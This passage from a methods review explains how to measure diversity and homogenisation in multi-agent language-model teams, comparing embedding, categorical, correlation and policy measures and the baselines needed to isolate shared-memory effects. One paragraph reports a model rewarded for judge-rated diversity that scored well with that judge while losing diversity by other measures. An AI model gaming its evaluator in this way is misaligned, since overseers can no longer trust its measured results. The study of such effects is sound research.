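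The two numbers disagree because the effective rank of $E$ uses the singular values, while the Vendi Score uses their squares, and squaring increases the largest share. The names are also confusing because, as Friedman and Dieng point out, the Vendi Score is itself an effective rank, but of $K$ instead of $E$. The Vendi Score is closer to ordinary counting. If nine agents write the same text and a tenth writes something unrelated, the Vendi Score is 1.38, which is what the entropy of a 90:10 split gives. The effective rank of $E$ is 1.75, the value for a 75:25 split.

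The gap widens as the team grows. Every pair of texts in this table has a similarity of 0.888, and only the number of texts changes.

| Texts | Mean pairwise distance | $1-\phi$ | Vendi Score | Effective rank of $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.038 | 1.37 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.052 | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 2.03 | 17.2 |

An effective rank of 17 is hard to accept as a count of distinct contributions when the embeddings of all 30 texts point in nearly the same direction. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the Vendi Score to a family of scores with an order $q$, where higher orders give more weight to the largest shares. The order-2 version is $1/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which is 1.16 for Patel's committee. An "effective number" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which matrix and order it used.

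Patel also showed that a perfect score need not reflect any difference in reasoning. The committee chose its final answer by a vote that gave more weight to agents whose embeddings were unlike the others'. In one version, Patel adjusted the embeddings before the vote so that they were at right angles to one another, which raised the effective rank to 3 without changing the agents' reasoning. The committee then answered 83% of problems correctly, compared with 87% using the original embeddings. In a second run, the figures were 84% and 85%.

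### Agreement with human judges

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* checks its diversity measures against human judgment. Five AI PhD students each compared 100 pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which kind of team had produced them, and chose the set with the more diverse research ideas. The Vendi Score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases, $1-\phi$ in 82% and mean pairwise distance in 81%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

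The ranking of the three measures is less certain than their general success, because each percentage point is only one of the 100 comparisons. The last two measures should have matched equally often if the sets were the same size and the embeddings had length 1. The students confirmed that every proposal was coherent and on topic, so the figures don't show how well the measures work on bad writing.

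Human ratings have their own bias. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated the diversity of sets of five stories. One method did worse on their ratings than on the automatic measure, possibly because people are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse.

### Rewording and shared topic words

Some measures of diversity can score a change of wording higher than a change of approach, which matters for a team meant to try different ideas. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 17 annotators judge whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach, for 80 pairs of solutions. They then reworded solutions lightly, for instance by writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$. After rewording, solutions with the same approach were farther apart than original solutions with different approaches, both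 in cosine distance and on a measure based on two-word sequences.

The usual measures could generally distinguish sets of four solutions that used one approach from sets that used two. They were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four, and other embedding models did no better. A language-model judge that grouped solutions by approach matched the human labels for 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. But such a judge stops being reliable once a model is trained to score well with it. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for diversity as rated by one judge, diversity fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to another.

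Shared subject matter causes the opposite error, because it makes different ideas look alike. Suppose each embedding consists of a common part, which reflects the topic, and a part of its own at right angles to it. If the common part makes up a fraction $a$ of the squared length, and the agents' own parts have a similarity of $r$, then

$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=a+(1-a)\,r$$

With $a=0.888$ and $r=0$, the similarity is 0.888, so Patel's figure could come from three unrelated lines of reasoning in texts that are mostly about the same problem. Patel accepts that embeddings partly confuse topic with reasoning, and an agent with only 128 tokens may not get far beyond restating the question. In the solutions Lee and colleagues studied, a word from one correct solution to a typical problem appeared on average in 61% of all the correct solutions to that problem. Showing that the roles had little effect would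 require comparing the 0.888 with a baseline, such as the similarity between the same agents without role prompts.

In this simple model, the pairwise distance is $(1-a)(1-r)$. If a team with shared memory and a team with private memories do the same task, $a$ cancels out of the ratio of their distances, but only if it is the same for both teams. It may differ, because agents that read a common log may quote or restate its entries. This raises $a$ even if their approaches stay as different as before. *More Is Not More* (2026) partly addresses a similar problem by extracting the individual opinions from each reply before embedding them, which reduces the influence of differences in format. Researchers who study shared logs could likewise remove quoted entries before embedding.

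These distortions can be large. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the diversity of ideas from people with that of ideas from a language model. The difference was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large on one embedding measure as on measures that sorted the ideas into categories.

### Nonsense, duplicates and the size of the set

Nonsense can raise a diversity score based on embeddings. If two agents give the same sensible answer and a third writes gibberish whose embedding is at right angles to theirs, the Vendi Score is 1.89, whereas three copies of the sensible answer would score 1. Friedman and Dieng advise using their score alongside a measure of quality, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality ratings into the score itself. A small team will find it simpler to remove unusable texts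 before scoring and report how many it removed.

Duplicates can also raise a score when they replace plans that lie between two extremes. Suppose A's plan uses only trees, D's uses only a neural network, and B and C propose different mixtures of the two, so that the embeddings of A, B, C and D lie at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The mean pairwise distance is 0.40 and the Vendi Score is 1.82. If B then copies A and C copies D, only two distinct plans are left, but the distance rises to 0.67 and the Vendi Score to 2.

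*Measuring Diversity* (2024) proposes three rules to exclude such behaviour. A score should rise when any pairwise distance grows and the rest stay the same, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, report that no standard measure satisfies all three, and they construct one that does for points in ordinary space. The Vendi Score with cosine similarity also breaks the first rule. Two texts whose embeddings are at right angles score 2, but two whose embeddings point in opposite directions score 1, the same as two copies. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, since embeddings of real texts on one task seldom point in opposite directions.

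The Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of texts, as the table above shows, so comparisons are fair only between sets of equal size. If one team wrote 30 texts and another ten, researchers can repeatedly draw ten of the 30 at random and average the scores. They should draw without replacement. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) explains that the ordinary bootstrap, which draws with replacement, puts duplicates into the sample and biases the score downwards. In that paper, a set of 73 websites had an order-2 score of 12.0, and repeated draws of 66 sites gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8.

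The Vendi Score stabilizes as the sample grows if the similarity function has a finite number of dimensions, according to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024). Cosine similarity on fixed-length embeddings meets this condition, but the Gaussian similarity function, which is also common, does not, and scores based on it did not stabilize in the paper's tests.

### Changing the embedding model

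A diversity score based on embeddings depends on which differences the embedding model captures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the Vendi Scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the language models. With an embedding model for style, they were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for the language models. The language models' essays covered nearly as wide a range of content but were much more uniform in style.

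Embedding models that all aim to capture meaning can disagree too. When Patel replaced nomic-embed-text with mxbai-embed-large on 50 of the problems, the mean similarity rose from 0.888 to 0.908. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the most diverse set of proposals had a Vendi Score of 8.08 with one embedding model and 5.85 with another. The paper reports that its five team structures rank in the same order under both models, but in its published scores two of them swap places by a tiny margin.

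Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the topics were. On real text, graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the sets' true order of diversity, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that they advise against it, although its performance depended on the embedding model. Their sets contained sentences from 10 to 50 Wikipedia topics, so this ranking of measures may not apply to three agents writing about one problem.

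### Change within an agent

Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, measures "coupling" between agents that communicate. Each agent judges a scenario about gender stereotypes by assigning probabilities to five labels. At intervals it receives its own earlier distribution, the average of the other agents' distributions and an instruction on how to weight them, such as 60% to its own and 40% to theirs. Liu then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's earlier blended distribution $p$ and its new answer $q$:

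$$JSD(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

The coupling factor is the mean divergence with communication divided by the mean divergence for isolated agents. Liu treats a value below 1 as homogenisation. Five GPT-4o agents had a factor of 0.803 when they exchanged messages and 0.978 when they did not. The factor was 1.082 when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the other agents' views.

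But this factor measures how much each agent's answers change, not how much the agents resemble each other. Two agents that gave opposite answers and never changed them would have a factor of 0, which counts as the strongest "homogenisation". The factor could be above 1 for five agents that switched between the same answers in unison. The messages also remind each agent of its own earlier view, which could make its answers steadier without any influence from the others. Liu acknowledges this and describes the measured effect as an upper bound on social influence.

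Liu's better evidence of homogenisation is a direct comparison over ten repetitions. The cosine similarity between different agents' answers was above 0.97 with messages and between 0.55 and 0.81 without them. But the agents were instructed to give weight to the group's average, so some of this convergence came from following that instruction.

### Which measures to report together

For teams of equal size on the same task, mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score are a reasonable pair, as long as the paper names the embedding model and the order of the score. Adding $1-\phi$ gives no new information. In a team of three, the Vendi Score also adds little, because the pairwise similarities are nearly equal and their mean almost determines the score. It is more useful to add a lexical measure and a count of distinct approaches from a judge that the researchers have checked against people,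 because these can fail in different ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly reports cosine distance, a lexical measure, the Vendi Score and a measure of whether outputs contradict each other, all for the same outputs.

Researchers should also repeat the analysis with a second embedding model. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) did this for three diversity measures, and its main conclusion held.

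The choice of which texts to compare matters as much as the formula. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, visible counts led separate groups to different hits. This suggests that diversity can fall within a team without falling between runs, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that the first implies the second. A study of shared memory therefore needs to measure diversity both within teams and between runs.

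If lexical diversity falls but the number of approaches doesn't change, this suggests that agents are copying phrases from the shared record. If the number of approaches falls while the wording stays varied, the team has lost the diversity it needs to explore, and a lexical measure alone would miss this loss.

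## Measuring diversity in what agents choose and do

Differences in what agents write may not match differences in what they do. One agent might defend decision trees because they cope well with holidays, and another because they train quickly. A measure of the two texts would show some diversity, even though both agents submit the same kind of model. Such a measure can also miss differences in action. Two customer-service agents might tell a traveller in nearly the same words that they have cancelled her flight, although only one looked up the booking first.

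*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 18 models from eight developers resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in wording and tool use. Each model handled 150 simulated requests from airline, retail and telecoms customers. A language-model judge rated similarity in wording from 1 to 5, and a separate measure, described below, gave similarity in tool use as a percentage. The two scores correlated only moderately, at 0.49. DeepSeek V3.1 in its non-reasoning mode was closer to Claude than Gemini 3 Pro was in wording (3.40 against 2.60), but further from it in tool use (75.1% against 78.5%). These agents shared no memory, because the study was looking for models that had learned from another model's output, but the results still mean that text is a poor substitute for a record of actions.

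### Choices among named options

Suppose ten agents work on the electricity forecast. At first, four use trees, three use neural networks and three use linear regression. After several rounds with a shared log, eight use trees and one uses each of the other methods. If $p_i$ is the share of agents that use method $i$, the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ falls from 1.09 to 0.64. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) points out that entropy measures uncertainty. Its exponential, however, is an effective number of methods, as in the Vendi Score, and falls from 2.97 to 1.89.

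Another measure starts from the chance that two random draws from the team give the same method, $\sum p_i^2$. Economists call this the Herfindahl index (*Beyond species-area curves*, 2026). Its inverse, the inverse Simpson index, is also an effective number. It falls from 1/0.34 = 2.94 to 1/0.66 = 1.52.

Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

$$D_q=\left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

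The Hill number of order 0 is the number of methods in use, the limit at order 1 is the exponential of entropy, and order 2 is the inverse Simpson index. Higher orders give more weight to dominant types and lower orders give more to rare types (*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, 2026), as with the Vendi Score.

| Agents per method | Methods in use ($q=0$) | Exponential of entropy ($q=1$) | Inverse Simpson ($q=2$) |
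|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3/3 | 3 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| 8/1/1 | 3 | 1.89 | 1.52 |
| 4/4/1/1 | 4 | 3.30 | 2.94 |

The best order depends on what the team is for. In a search where one success is enough, a single agent using an unusual method can be valuable, so a low order works well. If the team decides by majority vote, two lone dissenters have little influence, and the inverse Simpson index is closer to the team's real diversity.

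The 4/4/1/1 split shows that measured diversity depends on how the methods are categorized. Suppose the eight tree users consist of four with random forests and four with boosted trees, which are two ways of combining many decision trees. Counting these as separate methods restores the inverse Simpson index to 2.94 and raises the entropy-based number above its starting value. The team's apparent loss of diversity disappears, although the agents' choices have not changed. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* notes that Hill numbers ignore how similar the types are and assume that their true proportions are known. Researchers should therefore fix the categories before they look at the results.

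Ten agents also give only a rough estimate of the true proportions. If each agent chose at random among three equally likely methods, $\sum p_i^2$ would average 0.40 instead of 0.33, because two draws can land on the same agent, which always matches itself. Counting only pairs of different agents removes this bias. By that count, 27% of pairs match in the 4/3/3 team and 62% in the 8/1/1 team.

*Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) used entropy to compare teams of four simulated football robots that learned their own policies. When Balch rewarded each robot individually, all four learned the same attacking policy, so the entropy was 0, and on average they lost four goals to six. When the whole team shared each reward, the robots learned three different policies, with an entropy of 1.5 bits (an effective number of 2.8 policies), and won six goals to four.

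### Scores and opinions

When agents give numerical scores, variance is the natural measure of how much they differ, because it accounts for the distance between scores. A reviewer who gives 4 out of 5 is closer to one who gives 5 than to one who gives 1, but entropy would treat all three scores as equally different. However, variance doesn't show which score a group has converged on. It is zero whether four reviewers all compromise on 3 or all move to 5.

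Ganesh and colleagues therefore track three changes. Let $r^{(t)}$ be the agents' scores in round $t$, $e^{(t)}$ the distance from their average to the nearer end of the scale, and $s^{(t)}$ the distance the average moves between rounds $t$ and $t+1$.

- Conformity occurs when the variance falls: $\mathrm{Var}(r^{(t+1)})<\mathrm{Var}(r^{(t)})$.
- Polarisation occurs when the average moves closer to an end: $e^{(t+1)}<e^{(t)}$.
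- Inertia occurs when the average moves less than it did in the previous step: $s^{(t+1)}<s^{(t)}$.

The table applies the first two definitions to four reviewers who start with scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Scores | Variance | Distance of average from nearer end | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1 | 2 | |
| Compromise | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 | Conformity |
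| Stampede | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | Conformity and polarisation |
| Parallel drift | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | Polarisation |
| Two camps | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 4 | 2 | Neither |

Because the average stays in the middle, this definition does not classify the two camps as polarised, though most people would. It also misses a complete reversal. If a panel's average moves from 2 to 4, the verdict changes from poor to good, but the distance to the nearer end of the scale is 1 both times.

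Inertia is the hardest of the three to interpret. If the average score goes from 3.0 to 3.6 to 3.8 over three rounds, the change shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. This might happen because the agents have stopped responding to each other, or because they have found the right answer. The average can also stay the same while two reviewers swap scores.

Ganesh and colleagues note that the three changes can occur separately, and they treat the combination as the sign of homogenisation. But on a scale with fixed ends, polarisation can itself produce conformity, because scores have less room to vary as their average nears either end. With an average of $m$ on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can't exceed $(m-1)(5-m)$, which is 4 when the average is 3 but only 1.75 when it is 4.5. Agents who each become more enthusiastic on their own can therefore end up with more similar scores without influencing one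 another, which a solo run would reveal.

### Repeated decisions

If agents make many decisions in the same situations, researchers can check whether their choices change together. For $n$ agents with actions $a_i$, the mean pairwise correlation is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Corr}(a_i,a_j)$$

Correlation measures whether two agents' choices vary together, not how often they match. Two agents that independently choose trees 90% of the time agree on 82% of occasions, but their correlation is zero. Correlation is therefore useful for studying shared memory, because it discounts a fixed preference that comes from the agents' common prior. But if the agents converge completely and both choose trees every time, their choices don't vary and the correlation is undefined, so researchers need to report the rate of agreement as well.

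Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, show how correlation arises between agents that never communicate. They study the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides and the smaller side wins. In their model, each stronger agent works out from the public history which side the crowd favours, and picks the other side with probability $q$. If the two sides are favoured equally often over time, the correlation between two such agents is

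$$\rho=(2q-1)^2$$

With $q=0.8$, two agents choose the same side with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, and their correlation is 0.36. Chong and colleagues also ran a control in which the agents' shared rule ignored the crowd, and got the same correlation. The correlation shows that the agents follow a common rule, but not which rule or where it came from.

One way to narrow down the cause is to remove the part of each agent's behaviour that its visible surroundings explain. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a linear regression predicts each trading agent's action $\hat a_i$ from the state of the market. The researchers then correlate the parts that the predictions miss:

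$$\rho_{ij}=\mathrm{Corr}(a_i-\hat a_i,\ a_j-\hat a_j)$$

They fit the regression on one set of scenarios and calculate the correlation on another. The correction can matter a great deal because agents can behave alike without influencing each other. In *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (2025), the trading agents' strategies ended up correlated at between 0.74 and 0.90 even when the agents were isolated. But a linear regression removes only linear responses. If all the agents react to large price falls in the same non-linear way, some of that shared reaction will remain and could be mistaken for influence.

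Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* uses mean pairwise correlation to study shared retrieval, and reports that the correlation rises from 0.04 to 0.41 as the overlap ratio increases from 0 to 1.

Correlation between errors also gives an effective number. Averaging $N$ equally reliable estimates whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ is as good as averaging

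$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents on the same model had an error correlation of 0.68 across 50 questions, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents got 67.6% of questions right, against 70.2% for one agent alone. This measure requires questions with known answers. It captures the loss that matters to a team of reviewers more directly than the other measures do, because reviewers are useful only if they make different mistakes.

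When agents select several items at once, the Jaccard index measures their overlap as the number of items two agents both selected divided by the number that either selected. This overlap can be low even when the agents' overall rankings are similar. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models' stock rankings had a mean correlation of 0.47, but their top 75 stocks had a mean Jaccard overlap of only 6.1%, or about nine stocks in common. The overlap expected by chance also depends on the number of stocks available. Two random selections of 75 share about 11 stocks out of 500, but only two out of 3,000. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) compares portfolio overlap in communicating groups with overlap in an isolated group, which is a more practical baseline than chance.

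### Whole policies

A policy covers what an agent would do in every situation, including rare ones. Balch measures the difference between two robots by comparing their actions in each situation and weighting each disagreement by how often the robots encounter that situation. If two robots differ only in how they treat blue objects and there are no blue objects around, the measured difference is zero.

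To get from pairs to a whole team, Balch combines these distances with entropy. Robots go into the same cluster if their difference is at most $h$, and the entropy $H(h)$ of the clusters is then calculated for every value of $h$. Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE) is the total:

$$HSE=\int_0^\infty H(h)\,dh$$

Suppose A and B are a distance $x$ apart and C is $2x$ from both. While $h$ is below $x$, there are three clusters and the entropy is 1.585 bits. Between $x$ and $2x$, A and B form one cluster, and the entropy of a 2:1 split is 0.918 bits. Beyond $2x$ everyone is in one cluster and the entropy is zero, so HSE is $2.50x$. If C moves out to $4x$, HSE rises to $4.34x$, whereas the entropy of a fixed 2:1 split would not change. (Balch's own totals are a little lower because they use 0.811 for this split, which is the entropy of a 3:1 split.)

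*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) adapts HSE to language models. It represents each model by its scores on a fixed set of prompts and defines the distance between two models as one minus the cosine similarity of their scores. Three models that each solve a different one of three prompts have an HSE of 1.585, and three identical models have an HSE of 0. Adding a copy of one model to a varied group of three lowered the HSE from 0.654 to 0.607, so duplicates do not inflate it. A pool of 112 real models had an HSE of 1.62, only slightly higher than the 1.585 for three models that each solve a different prompt.

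This version can't distinguish between two models that solve the same prompts by different methods, because a model's scores show only which prompts it solved. This limitation matters for teams exploring a problem. Cosine similarity also ignores overall accuracy, which Huot and colleagues intended because they wanted to compare patterns of strengths.

Balch's method assumes that a robot always does the same thing in the same situation, which isn't true of language models. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, dropped this assumption for robots that learn by trial and error. They compare the probabilities that two robots assign to their possible actions, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They average this distance over the situations the robots met to get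 one figure for each pair. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the mean of these figures over all pairs, so it measures diversity in actions much as mean pairwise cosine distance measures it in texts.

SND falls when agents duplicate one another's behaviour, while HSE reflects the variety of behaviours present, so the two can change in opposite directions as a team grows. Bettini and colleagues trained robots to travel to two goals, with half the team assigned to each. As the team grew from two robots to eight, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81 because a larger share of pairs had the same goal, but HSE rose from 1.49 to 1.91. When every robot had its own goal, SND stayed close to 1.5 while HSE rose from 1.51 to 5.21.

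HSE and SND correspond to the two effective numbers for named choices. If the distance between any two forecasting methods is 1, HSE is the entropy in bits and SND is the fraction of agent pairs that use different methods. In the forecasting team, HSE falls from 1.57 to 0.92 and SND from 0.73 to 0.38, so the two measures agree when team size is fixed.

Huot and colleagues point out that SND requires all agents to assign probabilities to the same set of actions, which is impossible if they have different tools. When agents do choose from the same list, researchers can give each agent the same decision many times and compare how often they pick each action. They would have to freeze the shared memory during the test so that earlier answers don't get saved there and influence later ones.

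### Sequences of tool calls

Agents with the same job must often take the same steps. Every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, and counting that call as evidence of similarity would make all successful agents look alike. The tool-use measure from Yang and colleagues, Action Graph Similarity, is designed to exclude such steps. It represents each attempt as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. Links connect calls made one after another, or calls where one uses the result of another. The final score is the average of three parts:

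- Optional tools: how often two models make the same decision to use or skip a tool that the task does not require.
- Order: how similar the models are in looking things up before a change, checking the result afterwards and retrying after an error.
- Dependency: how similarly the models reuse the results of earlier calls, including how long their chains of dependent calls are.

For task $t$, the mandatory tools are those that every successful model used:

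$$F_t=\bigcap_{M\ \text{successful}}\mathrm{Tools}(M,t)$$

Yang and colleagues tested the measure by training one model on the output of another. The score between the student and its teacher rose, while the score between the student and an unrelated model fell. Older measures rose for both pairs, so they partly reflected the student's increased competence.

The definition of mandatory tools causes a problem if researchers apply it within one team. Suppose a note in the shared memory leads every agent to look up the booking before cancelling. All the successful attempts then include the lookup, so the formula classifies it as mandatory and excludes the habit that the memory spread. Researchers could avoid this by identifying mandatory tools from teams with private memories or from a wider range of models.

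The order and dependency scores also use cosine similarity, which compares proportions and ignores overall frequency. An agent that looks something up, checks it and retries 10% of the time gets the same order profile as one that does all three 90% of the time.

### Divergence and unpredictability across runs

To study between-run diversity, researchers can compare the choices made in parallel worlds, as Hashemi and colleagues did in their song experiment. The share of song $i$ in world $w$, written $p_w(i)$, is the fraction of that world's recommendations that it received. The researchers compare each world with an "independent" world in which agents couldn't see one another's recommendations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the shares have moved:

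$$D^{(w)}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_w(i)\ln\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

Before calculating the divergence, they add half a recommendation to every song's count in both worlds. Otherwise, one recommendation for a song that no agent chose in the independent world would make the divergence infinite.

Unpredictability measures how far the $W$ worlds differ from each other. It is the average difference in a song's share over all pairs of worlds and all $K$ songs:

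$$U=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2}{W(W-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|$$

The forecasting team example shows what each measure captures. Suppose independent agents choose the three methods equally often, and the team starts from scratch three times. The figures below leave out the half-count adjustment.

| Methods used in the three runs | Effective number within each run | Divergence | Unpredictability |
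|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods equally in every run | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only trees in every run | 1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Only trees, only networks, only regression | 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

Unpredictability measures diversity between runs. Divergence measures how far agents move from what they would have chosen alone, and it is the same whether all runs move in one direction or in three. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat divergence as a possible sign of herding, and look for high unpredictability before concluding that feedback has turned chance early events into lasting leads.

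Neither measure shows how diverse a single team is. A shared memory can even raise divergence by making agents more varied. If independent agents choose trees 90% of the time and networks 10%, and a shared log leads them to split evenly, the divergence is 0.51 even though the inverse Simpson index rises from 1.22 to 2. A study that reports divergence therefore also needs to report an effective number for each run.

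Chance also produces some divergence and unpredictability. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the chance level of unpredictability by randomly splitting the 1,440 agents in the independent world in half 1,000 times, so that each half had 720 agents, the same number as each of the other worlds. Chance has a much larger effect in small teams. For example, ten agents choosing independently among three equally likely methods would show an average divergence of about 0.1.

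Unpredictability is also hard to compare across experiments because its maximum is $2/K$, which is 0.67 for three methods but 0.04 for 48 songs. Dividing by the maximum, or by the level in the independent world as Hashemi and colleagues do in one analysis, makes comparison easier.

### Matching the measure to the behaviour

| Behaviour | Measure | Blind spot | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list | Effective number, from entropy or inverse Simpson | Treats similar options as completely different | One choice per agent and categories fixed in advance |
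| Scores and opinions | Variance, with conformity, polarisation and inertia | Ignores reasons; the polarisation test misses two opposed camps | Every agent's score in at least three rounds |
| Repeated decisions | Mean pairwise correlation | Does not identify the cause; undefined when choices never vary | Many decisions by all agents in the same situations |
| Mistakes | Effective number from error correlation | Covers only questions with known answers | Each agent's answers and the correct ones |
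| Selections of several items | Jaccard overlap | Ignores near misses; chance level depends on the number of items | Each agent's selection and a no-contact baseline |
| Patterns of success | Hierarchic Social Entropy | Ignores the method behind a correct answer | Scores for every agent on the same prompts |
| Policies | System Neural Diversity | Misses how agents cluster; requires one common set of actions | Action probabilities, or many repeats with the memory frozen |
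| Tool use | Action Graph Similarity | Can discard a habit that the whole team shares | Full logs of tool calls and an outside set of successful attempts |
| A group's departure from independent choice | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Also rises when agents become more varied | Choices in the group and in an independent run |
| Differences between runs | Unpredictability | Does not measure diversity within a team | Several parallel runs and a chance baseline |

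## Telling the effect of shared memory from other causes of similarity

A measure of diversity can show that all five agents on a team chose decision trees, but not why. The model they run on may favour trees. Each agent may have drifted towards them while rereading its own earlier work. The agents may have persuaded one another to use them, or they may all have read the same entry in a shared memory. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to compare runs that differ in only one of them.

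### The common prior

Anthropic attributes much of the similarity among its agents to a common prior, even in tasks with a huge number of options. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, it describes a swarm in which each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half decided to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can translate its own source code. In another experiment, agents managing job queues for a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

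These examples don't isolate the effect of the common prior, because the agents weren't cut off from each other. Those that chose the branch name shared a forum and a code repository, although these probably held little to copy yet. The agents with the impressive projects could also communicate. In the queue experiment, each agent may have been reacting to congestion the others caused.

Games without communication give cleaner evidence. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) covers more than 20 models in games where players cannot talk and have to rely on options that naturally stand out. The models often coordinated at least as well as people. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of the same model tended to pick the same action. This helped in games that reward matching, but the copies were also more likely to match than to differ in games where players do best by choosing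 different actions. Agents that are meant to spread out over several methods face this second kind of game.

Mixing models is only a partial remedy for similarity among agents. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, which gave the same wrong answer far more often than expected by chance, with the most accurate models doing so most often.

Agents with a strong common prior already behave alike, so a shared memory store has little diversity to remove. Researchers should therefore measure diversity before the agents have any contact, and use tasks on which independent agents differ.

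### Drift in agents that work alone

Fadel and colleagues created differences between agents by giving each one a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an initial opinion on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. These opinions ranged from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), with 12 agents on each side and one in the middle. All 25 agents in a run used the same small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). In every round, each agent wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and a different model rated the expressed opinion on a seven-step scale. In a sample of 1,473 texts, 92.5% of these ratings were within one step of a human's.

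In the solo runs, where agents reread only their own last reply, the average variance fell from 0.573 in round 1 to 0.315 in round 2, then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 until round 10. If rereading gradually reduced the agents' differences, the variance should have kept falling after round 2.

Fadel and colleagues accept that a change in the prompt may explain some of that step. Only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Agents with a strong opinion, for example, had to "argue forcefully and make no concessions". The common prior may also have contributed, because agents told to defend a position can slip back towards their model's own bias, but Fadel and colleagues did not test this. The 44% loss in the solo runs therefore does not measure drift alone, but it still works as a baseline for the groups, whose prompts changed in the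 same way.

### What conversation adds

Suppose a group's opinions start with a variance of 0.50 and end with a variance of 0.05. The same agents working alone end at 0.28. The group has lost 0.45, but the agents would have lost 0.22 without any contact, so the loss beyond solo is

$$(0.50-0.05)-(0.50-0.28)=0.28-0.05=0.23$$

Both runs use the same first round, so the starting variance cancels out instead of adding chance differences to the result.

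Conversation reduces diversity by 0.23 in agents that are already drifting. It might reduce diversity by more in agents that don't drift, say by 0.40, because it could also remove some diversity that drift would otherwise have removed first.

Fadel and colleagues made this comparison for 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run). They ran each combination once with solo agents and once in each of three networks. In the fully connected network, every agent reads all the others. In the small-world network, the agents form a ring and mostly read their nearest neighbors, with a few links across the ring. In the block network, the agents form two clusters, with many links within each and few between them.

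| Arrangement | Other agents each one reads | Mean variance in round 10 | Mean loss since round 1 | Runs that ended below solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | |
| Small world | 6 on average | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 |
| Two blocks | 6 to 7 on average | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 |

Over all 108 group runs, the loss beyond solo averaged 0.212, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.166 to 0.260. In ten runs the group kept more variance than its solo run. In four of those ten the difference was no more than 0.04, so some may be due to chance.

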